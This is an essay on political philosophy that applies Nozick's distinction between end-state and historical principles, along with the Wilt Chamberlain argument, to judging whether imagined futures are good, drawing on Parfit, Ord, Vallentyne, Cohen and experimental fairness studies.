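# End-state and historical principles for judging whether a future is good

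## The question, and three futures that end alike

People who compare possible futures usually compare what those futures contain, such as how long they last, how many people live in them, and how well those people live. They can also compare how those futures come about. A society might become prosperous through changes that its members understood and accepted, or a conqueror might force the same prosperity on it, and many people think this difference matters even if the two societies end up alike. In political philosophy, an *end-state principle* is a principle for judging a condition by its structure alone, whatever steps produced it. Under a *historical principle*, past actions and circumstances themselves affect the judgement. For whole futures, the question is whether a future is good only because of the condition it reaches, or also because people reached it by legitimate change. Change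 is legitimate in this sense if its steps are permissible and either the people affected consented to them or a procedure with the standing to decide on their behalf approved them.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002) drew this contrast in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The book defends a minimal state, one that protects only life, liberty, property and contract. It is also partly a reply to *A Theory of Justice*, which his Harvard colleague John Rawls had published three years earlier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* explains that Rawls's theory allowed the state to tax and redistribute for the sake of the worst off. Nozick called his own book a philosophical exploration rather than a political tract. He distinguished historical from end-state principles when writing about holdings, that is, who owns what and by what right. He did not offer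 the distinction as a test for the future of a whole civilisation, and it may need to change to serve as one.

### The three futures

In this example, a society's future has four periods of equal length, each with a score for welfare, meaning how well people's lives go for them. The population stays the same size and everyone alive in a given period fares equally well, so population size and inequality within a period don't affect the comparison. Welfare starts at 4 and ends at 10 in each of three possible futures.

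In future A, people reach the final condition through changes they discussed and accepted. In future B, a ruling group reaches the same condition by conquest. Welfare collapses, recovers a little, and then climbs to 10. The rulers then erase the record, so later generations believe their ancestors created their society through discussion. In future C, there is no war. A ruling group gradually and painlessly alters everyone's desires and temperament without asking, changing its own members last. Nobody afterwards knows this happened, and people in C also believe their society came about through discussion.

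| Future | How the change comes about | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Discussion and acceptance | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 26 |
| B | Conquest, then erasure of the record | 4 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 18 |
| C | Secret, painless alteration of everyone | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 26 |

Nobody could measure welfare this finely. In *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit uses similar figures in his own imaginary cases and warns that they suggest a precision that does not exist even in principle. He also asks readers to treat each extra unit as a roughly equal benefit, however well off the recipient is. The same convention applies here, because without it there would be no point in adding scores from different periods.

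Someone who looks only at the last period will rank the three futures equal, at 10 each. That is hard to believe about B, where the people of two periods lived through the conquest and its aftermath. On this view, their misery counts for nothing because it was over by the end.

Adding up the welfare in each period fixes this. B totals 18, while A and C total 26. The eight-point gap is the welfare lost to the conquest, four points in the second period and four in the third. Toby Ord gives a more developed version of this method in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, where he plots the value of humanity at each moment against time and treats the area under the curve as the value of the whole future. With four equal periods the area is the sum, so if the height of the curve is welfare, Ord's method gives the totals in the table.

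A and C remain tied because their scores agree in every column, so any rule that uses only those scores must rank them equally. This includes rules based on the average or the lowest score along the way, and rules that give a bonus for steady improvement or extra weight to later periods. A person who prefers A to C needs a reason other than the scores, and the only other difference in the story is how the change came about.

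### Why C is the test case

B is a poor example for showing that history matters, even though it seems the obvious one. It involves both a conquest and a loss of eight points, so someone who doesn't care at all how societies come about would still prefer A because of the points. C removes the suffering but keeps the lack of consent. If people still think A is better than C, they probably care at least somewhat about history.

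That is probably so, because there are other ways to arrive at that preference. One is to disbelieve the story. Rulers who secretly remade a population would make mistakes, the secret might leak, and their successors might use the same power for something worse. These fears are sensible, but they are about later welfare. They give a reason to put lower numbers in C's row, and someone with no other objection has no objection to C as described.

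A more serious reply is that C's numbers are already wrong. On this view, it is bad for a person when others remake her without her consent, even if she never feels it or learns of it, so C's second period deserves less than 5. The table excludes this harm by stipulation, because its scores cover how lives go apart from how the change was made. A defender of totals could include the harm, since Ord allows the height of his curve to reflect things other than wellbeing if each contribution to value has a date, as a secret alteration does. It is less clear how much to subtract, or whether the loss belongs only to the period of the alteration or also to everything that followed from it.

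A and C also differ in whether people are right about their past. In the last period of both futures, people believe that their society changed by discussion and consent, but they are right only in A. This difference would remain even if their beliefs, feelings and institutions matched exactly, because whether a belief about the past is true depends on the past. Anyone who counts the truth of such beliefs as part of the final condition is therefore already judging the future partly by its history.

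C is far-fetched, but a philosopher has defended something close to it. *Moral bioenhancement* is the use of biological means, such as a drug that increases empathy, to change people's moral motives and behaviour. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that humanity needs it to prevent "ultimate harm", their term for the annihilation of humanity or a condition so bad that life is not worth living. They concluded that it should be compulsory. *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (Crutchfield, 2019) argues that if the treatment ought to be compulsory, the authorities ought to give it in secret. Children would receive it along with their scheduled vaccinations. Nobody would tell them or their parents, it would not appear in their health records, and only a few people would know of the programme.

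Crutchfield argues that a compulsory programme of this kind is a matter of public health, and that by the standards of public health ethics a secret programme promotes liberty, utility, equality and autonomy better than an open one. An open programme would have less utility, for instance, because it would miss everyone who refused the treatment or obtained an exemption. Crutchfield concludes only that if the programme should be compulsory, it should be secret, and accepts that readers who find secrecy unacceptable may reject compulsion instead. The argument also assumes that the treatment is safe, effective and necessary to prevent catastrophe, though Crutchfield grants that no existing treatment is safe and effective enough. In C, the rulers make people better off, but the story does not say that anything terrible would have happened otherwise. So a person could accept every step of Crutchfield's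 argument and still condemn C.

### Good, just, and permissibly brought about

"A is better than C" is also ambiguous. It may mean that A is the better outcome, the one more worth hoping for. It may be a claim about justice, that in A people have what they are owed and stand in the right relations to one another, and in C they do not. Or it may be a claim about conduct, that the people who made A acted permissibly and the people who made C did not. These judgements often agree but can differ, and much of the argument over history is hard to follow until one knows which of them is in dispute.

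Parfit separates badness from injustice in the case of inequality. Some egalitarians think it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. Others think inequality is unjust, and Parfit observes that their complaint is strictly about how someone produced it, since on their view injustice always involves wrongdoing. The two camps disagree most plainly about differences that nobody caused, such as inborn differences in talent and health, which the first camp regrets in themselves and the second regrets only for any bad effects. The same distinction can apply to whole futures, since a plague that no one could have prevented would make a future worse without making it unjust.

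High scores can also go with gross injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Nozick's complaint about tables of figures with three ways of dividing income among three people. Incomes of 4, 22 and 13 give the largest total, 39, so anyone who wants the most income overall will choose that division. But in the encyclopedia's example, the person with 4 is a slave, the person with 22 owns him, and the person with 13 is the overseer. If the slave goes free, the incomes become 20, 8 and 8, and the total drops to 36. Someone who saw only the figures could not tell which division was just.

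It is harder to separate the justice of a condition from the conduct of those who brought it about, and Nozick seems to tie the two closely together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges this view with a case in which aggressors seize control of a coercive apparatus built up through years of murder and plunder. They then have a sincere change of heart and use their power only to stop violations of people's rights, by means that violate no rights themselves. They were plainly wrong to gain power as they did, but the legitimacy of the state they now run seems to depend at least mainly on how it behaves now. If so, B's last period might be a just society with a criminal origin, and perhaps C's might be too. Others will find this conclusion much too quick, particularly where the victims or their heirs are still waiting for redress.

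Permissible conduct does not guarantee a good result either. A people might fully discuss some great change, agree to it unanimously, and be miserable from then on, though nobody had wronged anybody. Ord warns that his framework covers only considerations of value, and not any part of morality unrelated to value, such as personal freedoms or unbreakable rules. A reader can therefore accept that A and C tie at 26 and still hold that no one may ever do what C's rulers did. That reader thinks history limits what people may do but does not affect how good the result is.

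One way to tell the positions apart is to imagine a spectator who cannot affect the outcome. She learns that either A or C will happen. She has no decision to make, so rules about what she may do give her no reason to prefer either. If she still has reason to hope for A, and the reason is not a doubt about the numbers, then how a future comes about affects how good it is. If she has no such reason, the objection to C may be entirely to what its rulers did.

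### What "final condition" can mean

The three futures end alike only because the story stops after four periods. A real future might have no last day, or none that anyone could identify in advance. Even if it has one, that day may be a strange basis for judging the whole future. Ord's illustrative curve, for example, rises to a peak, dips, rises to a higher peak, declines and then breaks off, and nobody would judge that whole history by its final moment.

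So "final condition" can mean two things. The first is a *settled condition*, an arrangement that a society reaches and then keeps. Wells (1905), in *A Modern Utopia*, found this ideal in pre-Darwinian utopias, which he described as "perfect and static States" where one happy and virtuous generation follows another without change. He thought a modern utopia had to be "kinetic", a hopeful stage in a long ascent. William MacAskill makes a related point in an essay on the transition to advanced AI, which the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026. He recommends that society aim for "viatopia", a position from which it can steer itself towards a very good outcome, and cautions against having an ultimate end-state in mind. By "end-state" he means a permanent destination, which is narrower than Nozick's sense.

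Suppose period four is a settled condition and the society stays at 10 for *n* further periods. The totals for A and C become 26 + 10*n*, and the total for B becomes 18 + 10*n*. After a thousand further periods that is 10,026 against 10,018. The conquest still lowers B's total by eight points, but eight points are now less than a tenth of one per cent of the whole. Some people will accept this as the right sense of proportion about a long future, while others will take it as evidence that lost welfare was never the main thing wrong with the conquest. If the good condition lasts for ever, all three totals are infinite and adding up no longer ranks the futures, which is one reason Ord restricts his framework to futures of finite length.

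"Final condition" may instead mean the *whole series* of conditions, from the first period to the last. That suits Wells's kinetic utopia, which never settles. Judging the whole series still means applying an end-state principle, because all that counts is how well people fare at each time, not what anyone did to bring that about. It can look historical because B's bad periods count against it even after they are over. But in his chapter on distributive justice, Nozick classes a structural principle as an end-state principle even when it is applied to a sequence of moments and lets a gain at one time make up for a loss at another. A and C match on either interpretation, since they settle at the same 10 and pass through the same 4, 5 and 7 on the way.

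## End-state, patterned and historical principles in Nozick

Nozick opens chapter 7 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* by objecting to its title, "Distributive Justice". The word "distribution" makes people imagine someone handing out a supply of goods by some rule, as an adult might cut a pie for children and then adjust the slices. He thinks nobody does this in a free society. People get what they have from others, through exchange or as a gift. The overall result comes from many separate decisions, as it does when people choose whom to marry. He therefore prefers to write about *holdings*, and asks how a person becomes entitled to hold something.

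### The entitlement theory

His answer covers three topics. *Acquisition* is about how someone may come to own a thing that nobody held before. *Transfer* is about how a holding may pass from one person to another, which allows gifts and voluntary exchange but rules out theft and fraud. *Rectification* is about what people should do when someone has broken the rules of acquisition or transfer. Nozick admits in his preface that he doesn't state any of the three principles in full. He offers an outline of a theory, which is easier to apply to other subjects than a finished code of property law would be.

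For a world without injustice, he gives an inductive definition, meaning one that specifies a starting case and a step that can be repeated. In substance it has three rules:

1. Whoever justly acquires an unheld thing is entitled to it.
2. Whoever receives a thing by a just transfer, from a person entitled to it, is entitled to it in turn.
3. Nobody is entitled to anything except through rules 1 and 2, applied as often as necessary.

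Suppose a woman gathers driftwood that belongs to no one and builds a chair. She gives the chair to her son, who sells it to a neighbour. The neighbour's title depends on one use of rule 1 and two uses of rule 2. On this theory, a distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold, so its justice depends only on the justice of the individual holdings.

Nozick argues that just steps preserve justice in the way that valid rules of inference preserve truth. Valid rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, however many times one applies them. Likewise, if a situation S₀ is just, and every step from S₀ to S₁, from S₁ to S₂ and so on up to Sₙ is just, then Sₙ is just too. One can know this without checking how much anyone has in Sₙ.

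Nozick also explains where the comparison fails. A statement is true if someone *could* deduce it from true premises by valid rules, even if nobody ever writes out the proof. But the fact that a situation *could* have arisen by just steps does not make it just. A thief's victims could have given him their goods, but they did not, so he has no right to them. Justice in holdings therefore depends on what people actually did.

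Rule 3 creates another difference, because an argument with false premises can still happen to have a true conclusion, but a person cannot become entitled to something by that kind of luck. If the son had stolen the chair from his mother, the neighbour would not be entitled to it, even if he paid a fair price and suspected nothing, and only rectification could correct the injustice.

The thief example applies directly to the three futures. In future A, people change their society by discussion, which shows that the people of future C could have reached the same condition without secret alteration and with the same welfare along the way. On Nozick's view, this possibility does not justify what C's rulers did, just as the possibility of gifts does not entitle the thief to what he stole. It would be enough to show that C is just if justice worked like proof.

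### The kinds of principle

Under a *time-slice principle*, the justice of a distribution depends only on who has what at one moment, as assessed by some structural rule. Nozick's example is a utilitarian who prefers whichever distribution has the larger sum of utility and uses equality to break ties. Two distributions with the same profile of shares are equally just under such a principle, whoever holds which share. If one person has ten and another has five, and they swap, the profile doesn't change, so the two distributions are equally just even if the swap happened by robbery.

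Nozick thinks most people would also want to know how the members of a society came to have their shares. When they see that some people are in prison and have very little, they ask whether the prisoners committed murder or war crimes before deciding whether this is unjust. He makes the same point about desirable things with the example of a socialist who believes that workers are entitled to the full product of their labour. If a society had exactly the spread of large and small shares this socialist wants, but with the workers' and capital owners' shares swapped, the socialist would still object, even though the two distributions have the same structure. Nozick thinks the socialist is wrong about which kinds of production create which entitlements, but right to look at how the shares came about.

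Nozick counts a structural rule as an end-state principle whether it covers one time slice or a sequence of them, so looking at more than one moment would not help. His reason is that past events affect the figures, but nobody can infer the events from the figures. In future B, welfare falls from 4 to 1 because of a conquest, but a drought could have produced the same 4, 1, 3 and 10 without anyone wronging anyone else. A person who adds up each row gets 18 both times and cannot tell which society was conquered.

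Unlike end-state principles, *historical principles* hold that past circumstances or actions can give people different entitlements or deserts. Moving from one distribution to another with the same profile can therefore be unjust.

Nozick also distinguishes patterned principles from unpatterned ones. A principle is *patterned* if it requires shares to vary with some natural dimension, or with a weighted sum or ranking of a few such dimensions. "To each according to his moral merit" is patterned, and it is also historical if merit depends on what people have done. "To each according to his IQ" is patterned but not historical. To apply it, one would have to add each person's IQ to a table of shares, but would not need to know about anyone's past actions. Nozick's own theory is historical but not patterned. In a society that follows it, people may earn wages, win at gambling, receive gifts,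 collect interest or find things. No single dimension explains who ends up with what, although each holding has an intelligible origin. Nozick grants that parts of the result will show a pattern, since people often pay those who benefit them, but he denies that justice requires one. He also argues that free exchange soon upsets any pattern, as when fans choose to pay extra to see the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain.

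These kinds of principle give different results for the three futures.

| Kind of principle | What one must know to apply it | Result for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slice | Who has what at one moment | All three tie in the last period |
| End-state, over a sequence | Who has what at every moment | A and C tie; B is worse if one adds up welfare |
| Patterned but not historical (IQ) | Who has what, and a label for each person | A and C tie, unless the secret alteration changes the labels |
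| Patterned and historical (moral merit) | Who has what, and what each person has done | B and C are unjust while wrongdoers fare as well as their victims |
| Historical but unpatterned (entitlement) | How people came to have what they have | A is just if it started justly; B is unjust without repair; C is unclear |

The result for merit comes from the stipulation that everyone alive in a period fares equally well. The conquerors in B and the rulers in C therefore do as well as the people they wronged, and a believer in merit will say that they should do worse. Once the wrongdoers have died, this objection may no longer apply, because the people of the last period may all be about equally good, and equal shares would then match their merits. A judge who cares about merit looks at the past, but only at what the people now receiving shares have done.

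Under the entitlement theory, an injustice is not undone when the wrongdoers die. If the conquerors in B seized land, their heirs have no better title to it than the neighbour has to the stolen chair. C is harder because Nozick's rules cover only people's holdings, and C's rulers need not have taken any. They changed people's desires and characters. Nozick's theory of holdings, as he states it, has no rule for this case, although the way the future came about matters most here.

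### Objections to the definitions

Nozick's definition of "historical" seems too weak. It makes a principle historical if past actions *can* create different entitlements, and even a utilitarian can agree that they do. Suppose a farmer promises a labourer a tenth of the harvest in return for a summer's work. A utilitarian will normally want the labourer to get his share, because he has made plans that depend on it and because people work harder when others keep their promises. In that sense his past work has given him a claim. Yet utilitarianism is one of Nozick's main examples of an unhistorical view.

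A stronger definition would require that the past matter in itself, apart from its effects on how well people fare. A principle is historical in this sense if its judgement can change when everyone's welfare stays the same at every time, including the past, and only the way it came about differs. Utilitarianism fails this test, because the labourer's claim disappears once the broken promise makes no difference to anyone's welfare at any time. The comparison between A and C applies the test to whole societies. Many arguments for consent and fair procedure would also fail it, since people often value these things because they prevent revolts or expose mistakes.

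A different problem is that the categories overlap. Schmidtz (2006), in the chapter *Nozick*, observes that the seemingly simple contrast between history and pattern becomes at least three categories, perhaps four, that are hard to keep apart. He agrees that time-slice principles have a major problem, but points out that not all patterned principles are time-slice principles. The example of the prisoners is a good objection to principles based only on present shares. But if shares should follow merit, they also depend on who committed the crimes, so Nozick needs a separate argument against patterned principles of this kind.

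Schmidtz also separates time-slice principles from other end-state principles with the example of two families, the Smiths and the Joneses, who have the same jobs at the same factory. The Joneses are three years older and started work three years earlier, so they get their seniority pay rises three years before the Smiths. An egalitarian who compares their incomes year by year will find an inequality this year and again next year, but one who compares lifetime incomes may find none. The choice between these views matters a great deal for a long future in which generations take turns being richer or poorer, even though Nozick counts both as end-state views.

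A theory can also combine different kinds of principle. Russell (1987) argues in *Nozick, Need and Charity* that a complete theory of justice needs both entitlement and patterned principles, because goods differ in importance. On his view, people should get medical care according to need because it is essential to a decent life, while titles and exchange can settle who gets less important goods such as haircuts. Nozick would object that the resources for medical care already belong to someone. Russell replies that people are obliged to be charitable, and that this obligation limits what they are entitled to. A similar view of futures could require both that changes be legitimate and that no generation fall below some minimum. B would then fail both requirements, and C would fail only because of how it came about.

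### Do most people reject time-slice principles?

Nozick supports his claim about what most people think with examples rather than surveys. Economists have since tested a similar claim. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, hired 1,334 people through an online labour market to do short tasks. For each task, they paired the workers at random and assigned six dollars to one worker in each pair and nothing to the other. They then recruited 2,000 "spectators", half in the United States and half in Norway. Each spectator decided whether to move money between two workers, knowing that the decision would determine what the workers were paid.

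Each spectator faced one of three situations, assigned at random. In the first, a lottery had decided which worker had the six dollars. In the second, the money had gone to the more productive worker. In the third, a lottery had again decided, but every dollar given to the worker with nothing took two dollars from the other. The workers had not known beforehand how much the tasks would pay, so spectators had no reason to think that the prospect of a bonus had made anyone work harder.

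The lottery and productivity versions have the same shares, six and nothing, and the same options for changing them. Someone who relies only on a time-slice principle should therefore make the same choice in both. But 53.5 per cent of American spectators divided the money equally after a lottery, and only 15.3 per cent did so when it had gone to the more productive worker. In Norway the share fell from 78.4 to 35.6 per cent. The cost of redistribution made much less difference. On a scale from 0, where both workers get the same, to 1, where one gets everything, allocating the money by productivity instead of by lottery raised the average inequality that spectators chose by about 0.20 in the United States and 0.15 in Norway. Making redistribution costly raised it by about 0.01 and 0.05, and neither of these two increases was statistically significant at the usual threshold.

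These results show that many people use information that a time-slice principle leaves out. It is less certain that most people do. Each spectator made only one choice, so the researchers estimated how common each view was by comparing the groups. They estimate that 37.5 per cent of Americans and 42.5 per cent of Norwegians are "meritocrats", who accept inequality that comes from productivity but not from luck. They estimate that another 15.3 per cent of Americans and 35.6 per cent of Norwegians are egalitarians, who would divide the money equally in either case. The egalitarians' choices are consistent with a time-slice principle of equality.

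Whether Nozick is right therefore depends largely on why 29.4 per cent of Americans and 13.8 per cent of Norwegians left all the money with the lottery winner. Almås and colleagues call these spectators libertarians and connect their view with Nozick's. If they left the money alone because it already belonged to the winner, they too were judging by history. Together with the meritocrats they would make up about 67 per cent of Americans and 56 per cent of Norwegians, and Nozick would be right about both countries. But perhaps they did not care how two strangers divided six dollars. Fewer than 1 per cent of all spectators gave the larger share to the worker who started with nothing, although by a time-slice principle it is equally just for either worker to have all six dollars. This may be a sign of respect for the winner's title, or it may be a sign that people who don't care leave things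 as they find them.

Even a clear majority against time-slice principles would give little support to the entitlement theory in particular, because the most common view in both countries, the meritocrats', is patterned. Some meritocrats may not be judging by history either. *The Talent Paradox* (2026), a study by Björn Bartling and colleagues in the *European Economic Review*, found that Americans accept inequality caused by talent more readily than inequality caused by luck, even after accounting for how much control they think people have over each. Talent is more like IQ in Nozick's example than like a past action, so a person who rewards it for its own sake is following a pattern and may have no interest in what anyone has done.

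*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison beyond the West with a larger experiment, involving more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. It again found that the source of inequality mattered substantially more than the cost of redistribution. Countries differed mainly over whether inequality caused by luck is fair, and the meritocratic view was most common in Western countries. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a news release on the study's publication in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026, adds that majorities in countries such as China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck.

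All of this is evidence about what people believe, and a common belief about fairness can be wrong. Huang and Mo (2023), in *Meritocracy as a WEIRD Phenomenon*, report that people in many non-Western countries often regard inequalities based on gender, race or religion as fair and see no need to correct them. Few readers will conclude that these inequalities are therefore fair in those countries. Self-interest may also influence the answers, since Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, found that richer people within a country tend to be more meritocratic. Nozick warns in his preface that the correct view in ethics may not be what people naturally think. The experiments also concern only a few dollars and two strangers. They cannot show whether A is a better future than C, although they make it harder to dismiss concern with the past as a philosopher's eccentricity.

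### From holdings to futures

Nozick's entitlement theory is about things people can own, such as a chair. Nobody owns a future in that way, so each part of the theory needs a substitute before it can apply to whole societies.

Nozick's chain of titles starts when someone takes a thing that no one holds, but no society starts with nothing. The people in the first period of A, B and C already have laws, customs and property. We know their welfare score is 4, but not whether they acquired any of this justly. If they did not, free discussion afterwards does not make future A just, because just steps lead to a just result only from a just starting point. One could trace the history back as far as the records go, or treat the present as a clean start, but either choice looks arbitrary.

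Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, suggests a better starting point, though he is writing about persons and property, not the future of societies. He points out that the principles of acquisition, transfer and rectification leave out the rights people have before they acquire anything, such as the right not to be struck or killed. It is implausible that people get these rights by acquisition or transfer, so he adds a principle of *initial rights*. With this addition, a long future has a new starting point each time a person comes to have such rights, rather than a single one in the remote past. Nobody's claim against being struck then depends on whether her great-grandparents acquired their land fairly.

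Initial rights also help in judging future C. If people have rights over their minds as well as their bodies, C's rulers violated those rights without taking anyone's property. The argument is clearest for the adults whom the rulers altered. It is weaker for those born later into a society whose desires the rulers had already shaped, because every child acquires desires from a society that it did not choose.

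The account of which steps are permitted needs more work. Nozick's transfers usually involve two people, and he argues that third parties have no complaint because they keep everything they had before. This is much less plausible when a society changes its constitution, its religion or the character of its members, because such changes also affect people who object to them and people who are not yet born. Requiring everyone's consent would block almost every change. Letting some people consent for others requires a legitimate procedure for deciding on their behalf, which the theory of holdings does not supply. The theory also offers little guidance on changes that nobody decides on, such as a drought or the slow drift of a language, though presumably these wrong no one.

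A historical principle can turn into a patterned or end-state one if it defines the permitted steps by where they lead. Nozick considers an example in a footnote. Someone could invent a "principle of transfer" that requires everyone with more than the average income to give the excess to people below the average. This would look like a rule about steps, but its purpose would be to produce a pattern. He suggests excluding such obligatory transfers from the definition. Similarly, if "legitimate change" means any change that leads to a high enough level of welfare, then C's rulers acted legitimately, and the historical view has become an end-state view.

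Repair is the hardest part to carry over. Nozick expects a principle of rectification to use the best estimate of what people would have held if the injustice had not occurred. For stolen land, this gives at least a rough target. In C, if people would otherwise have followed the path of A, they would have had the same welfare in every period, so comparing scores shows no loss to make good. Secretly changing everyone back would repeat the offence, and openly forcing them to change back would impose a change on people who now value the desires they have. Telling them the truth and letting them decide might be a better remedy, but it would not return a holding to anyone.

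A related difficulty arises for property. If a thief steals something and destroys it, nobody is left holding stolen goods, so the remaining distribution appears just. Vallentyne, who attributes the objection to Davis, replies that the thief owes compensation and is therefore holding some property that should go to the victim. This reply works while the thief is alive and has something to give. But by the last period of C, the rulers may have died long ago, and perhaps nobody holds what the victims were owed.

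Even someone who solved all these problems and had a complete account of which futures come about justly would not have an account of which futures are good. The entitlement theory, as Nozick sketches it, sorts distributions into just and unjust ones but does not rank those within either group. On this theory, if two societies start out equally just, and one ruins itself by unanimous agreement while the other prospers by unanimous agreement, they remain equally just.

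Nozick can leave such rankings out without error because they are not his subject. Vallentyne argues that Nozick is best read as concerned only with enforceable duties owed to individuals, a small part of morality that excludes what would be desirable and any duties owed to nobody in particular. Nozick's later work is consistent with this reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to describe ethics as having several layers, and held that a society may enforce only the layer of negative rights, which are rights against interference by others.

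Someone could therefore accept a version of the entitlement theory for futures and conclude only that C's rulers wronged people, who may be owed a remedy. To conclude that C is a worse future than A, she must also believe that an injustice in how a future came about makes that future less good. Nozick does not argue for this claim in his chapter.

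## Whether a fixed ideal can survive free choices

Nozick does, however, argue against trying to secure a good future by choosing an ideal condition and keeping society in it. His example is about money and a basketball player. The argument applies to other ideals too, although the objections to it become more serious over longer periods.

### The Wilt Chamberlain argument

Nozick asks readers to pick the distribution of holdings they think best, such as equal shares, and to suppose that a society has achieved it. He calls this distribution D1. Wilt Chamberlain, who draws large basketball crowds, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of each ticket to a home game. The fans come gladly, and each drops the 25 cents into a separate box with his name on it. A million people attend over the season, so Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, which is more than anyone else has.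 The society now has a new distribution, D2.

Nozick thinks it is very hard to say what is unjust about D2. One can set out his reasoning in steps:

1. D1 is just, because the reader chose it as the best distribution.
2. If D1 is just, people are entitled to their shares under it, and may therefore spend them or give them away.
3. Each spectator freely gives Chamberlain 25 cents that she could have spent on a film or some sweets.
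4. Everyone else still has the share they had under D1.
5. If people move from a just distribution to another by voluntary transfers, and outsiders keep their shares, the new distribution is just.
6. So D2 is just.
7. D2 does not fit the pattern that D1 fitted.
8. So a distribution can be just without fitting that pattern.

Suppose the reader's preferred pattern is equality, with $10,000 for each person. After the season, Chamberlain has $260,000 and a fan who went to one game has $9,999.75. An egalitarian who objects to the new distribution (D2) has to explain how it became unjust, since the original distribution (D1) was just and nobody stole or cheated afterwards.

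The example does not depend on sport or a market economy. Nozick imagines a socialist society in which someone melts down a few of his own possessions to build a machine, gives a weekly philosophy lecture to anyone who will turn its crank, and trades what it makes. Private ownership of the means of production has returned. To prevent this, the society would have to "forbid capitalist acts between consenting adults".

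Nozick concludes from such cases that no society can continuously realise an end-state or patterned principle without continuously interfering in people's lives. It must either stop people from making transfers they want to make or keep taking from people what others have chosen to give them. He considers the reply that people might choose not to upset the pattern, but calls this unrealistic because they would all have to want the pattern more than anything that conflicts with it, know which of their actions would disturb it, and coordinate with millions of strangers.

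This conclusion about interference is separate from step 8. Like laws against theft, a pattern might need constant enforcement and still be what justice requires. Another pattern might be easy to maintain even though justice doesn't require it.

### The argument applied to a future

One can apply the argument to a whole society's future by replacing the distribution of money with any arrangement people might think ideal. Suppose a society decides that the best way to live is in ten towns of a thousand people each. It builds the towns by means that everyone accepts and lets people live where they like. Each year, 2 per cent of the people in nine of the towns move to the tenth, perhaps because they have friends there. If births balance deaths in every town, after ten years the nine towns have about 817 people each and the tenth has about 2,650. All the moves were voluntary, but nobody chose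 this result, because each person chose only where to live.

The society can now stop people from moving, send some of them back, or give up the ideal. It could also change people so that they never want to leave, as the rulers do in future C. Nozick alludes to this when he asks whether people who don't care about the pattern are to be "reeducated". The fact that a society has kept exactly the same form for centuries without visible force is therefore weak evidence that its members have been free to change it.

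An ideal that leaves no room for choice would avoid the difficulty, but few people would want to live in it. Most ideals combine a fixed arrangement with some freedom, and it is hard to maintain both. Nozick supports this with a result by the economist Amartya Sen. Two people, Ann and Bob, rank four possible states of society, W, X, Y and Z. Ann's order is W, X, Y, Z and Bob's is Y, Z, W, X. Ann has the right to decide whether X or Y ranks higher for society, and Bob has the same right over Z and W. Both prefer W to X and Y to Z, so society should too. Ann's right puts X above Y, and Bob's puts Z above W. The social ranking then goes W, X, Y, Z and back to W, so no state ranks highest.

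Nozick thinks that people settle some features of the world by exercising their rights, and that society chooses only among the possibilities that remain. He therefore rejects treating a right as a say in how possible futures are ranked. A planner who ranks whole futures first and considers people's freedom afterwards has the order wrong. If the top-ranked future leaves people any real choices, something must stop those choices from turning it into a different future.

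### Exact and loose patterns

The more exact a pattern is, the more interference it needs. The plan for ten towns fails as soon as one person moves without another taking her place. A rule that every town must have between 500 and 3,000 people would still be met after ten years, although the tenth town would pass the upper limit about three years later if people kept moving at the same rate. Vallentyne similarly argues that keeping wealth equal at every moment would require constant adjustment, but ensuring that everyone has enough to live on each year would rarely require large changes in a fairly prosperous society that began with just shares.

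Nozick grants that some very weak patterns might survive people's free choices. He guesses that any pattern is either unstable or one that the entitlement system would satisfy anyway. He also suggests investigating whether a pattern might restore itself without anyone intending it. For example, if rents rose in the tenth town as it grew, fewer people would move there and some might leave. A population range could then last without official enforcement, though an exact number would still be unlikely to.

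Vallentyne also objects that Nozick's own system interferes with people all the time. A state that protects property threatens anyone who might use something without its owner's permission, stops those who try, and punishes those who succeed. Nozick would say this interference is justified because the things belong to their owners. But then the argument depends more on what people own than on how much the state interferes with them.

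Step 2 is open to question for the same reason. It assumes that people may pass on their just shares without conditions. Vallentyne imagines a different kind of ownership, in which rights over resources lapse once a person holds more than 150 per cent of the average share, and the excess goes to the king. If the average is $10,000, the ceiling is $15,000, so Chamberlain must hand over $245,000 of his $260,000. The fans' gift is still valid, but they could give him only the limited right they had. Justice then requires moving money even though nobody's rights have changed in an unauthorised way. A reader whose favourite D1 includes limits of this kind can accept every transfer in the story and still reject D2.

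Another way to avoid constant adjustment is to equalise only the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "starting-gate" principles, under which everyone begins with, say, the same wealth and may then use it as they please. Chamberlain's fortune is no objection to such a principle, since it arose after the start. But children depend on their parents, so giving every child an equal start will often mean giving more to parents who have lost or spent what they had. Because children are always being born, the principle ends up requiring continuing redistribution over many generations.

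### People who never joined the exchange

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen published a reply to Nozick in 1977. The reprinted version, *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (Cohen, 1995), says that its immediate aim is to refute Nozick's main argument against socialism, and that any criticism of his defence of capitalism is indirect. One of Cohen's objections is that each fan wants to see a game and may not think about what Chamberlain will be able to do with $250,000. Philosophy Etc (2005), a philosophy blog, quotes Cohen's point that one reason for limiting what a person may hold, however he came to hold it, is to keep him from gaining "an unacceptable amount of power over others". A fan willing to pay 25 cents to see Chamberlain play is not necessarily willing for Chamberlain to receive the money. In an egalitarian society, most people might decide that the game was not worth the class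 divisions that could follow.

The fans could all foresee the danger of Chamberlain's power, wish that nobody would pay him, and still buy tickets. Each fan supplies only a millionth of his gain, so one who stayed home would miss the game and leave his power almost unchanged. A law against such contracts might then give the fans what they want but cannot achieve separately. It would also bind fans who understand the consequences and are happy to pay, and Nozick would ask what right the others have to prevent them.

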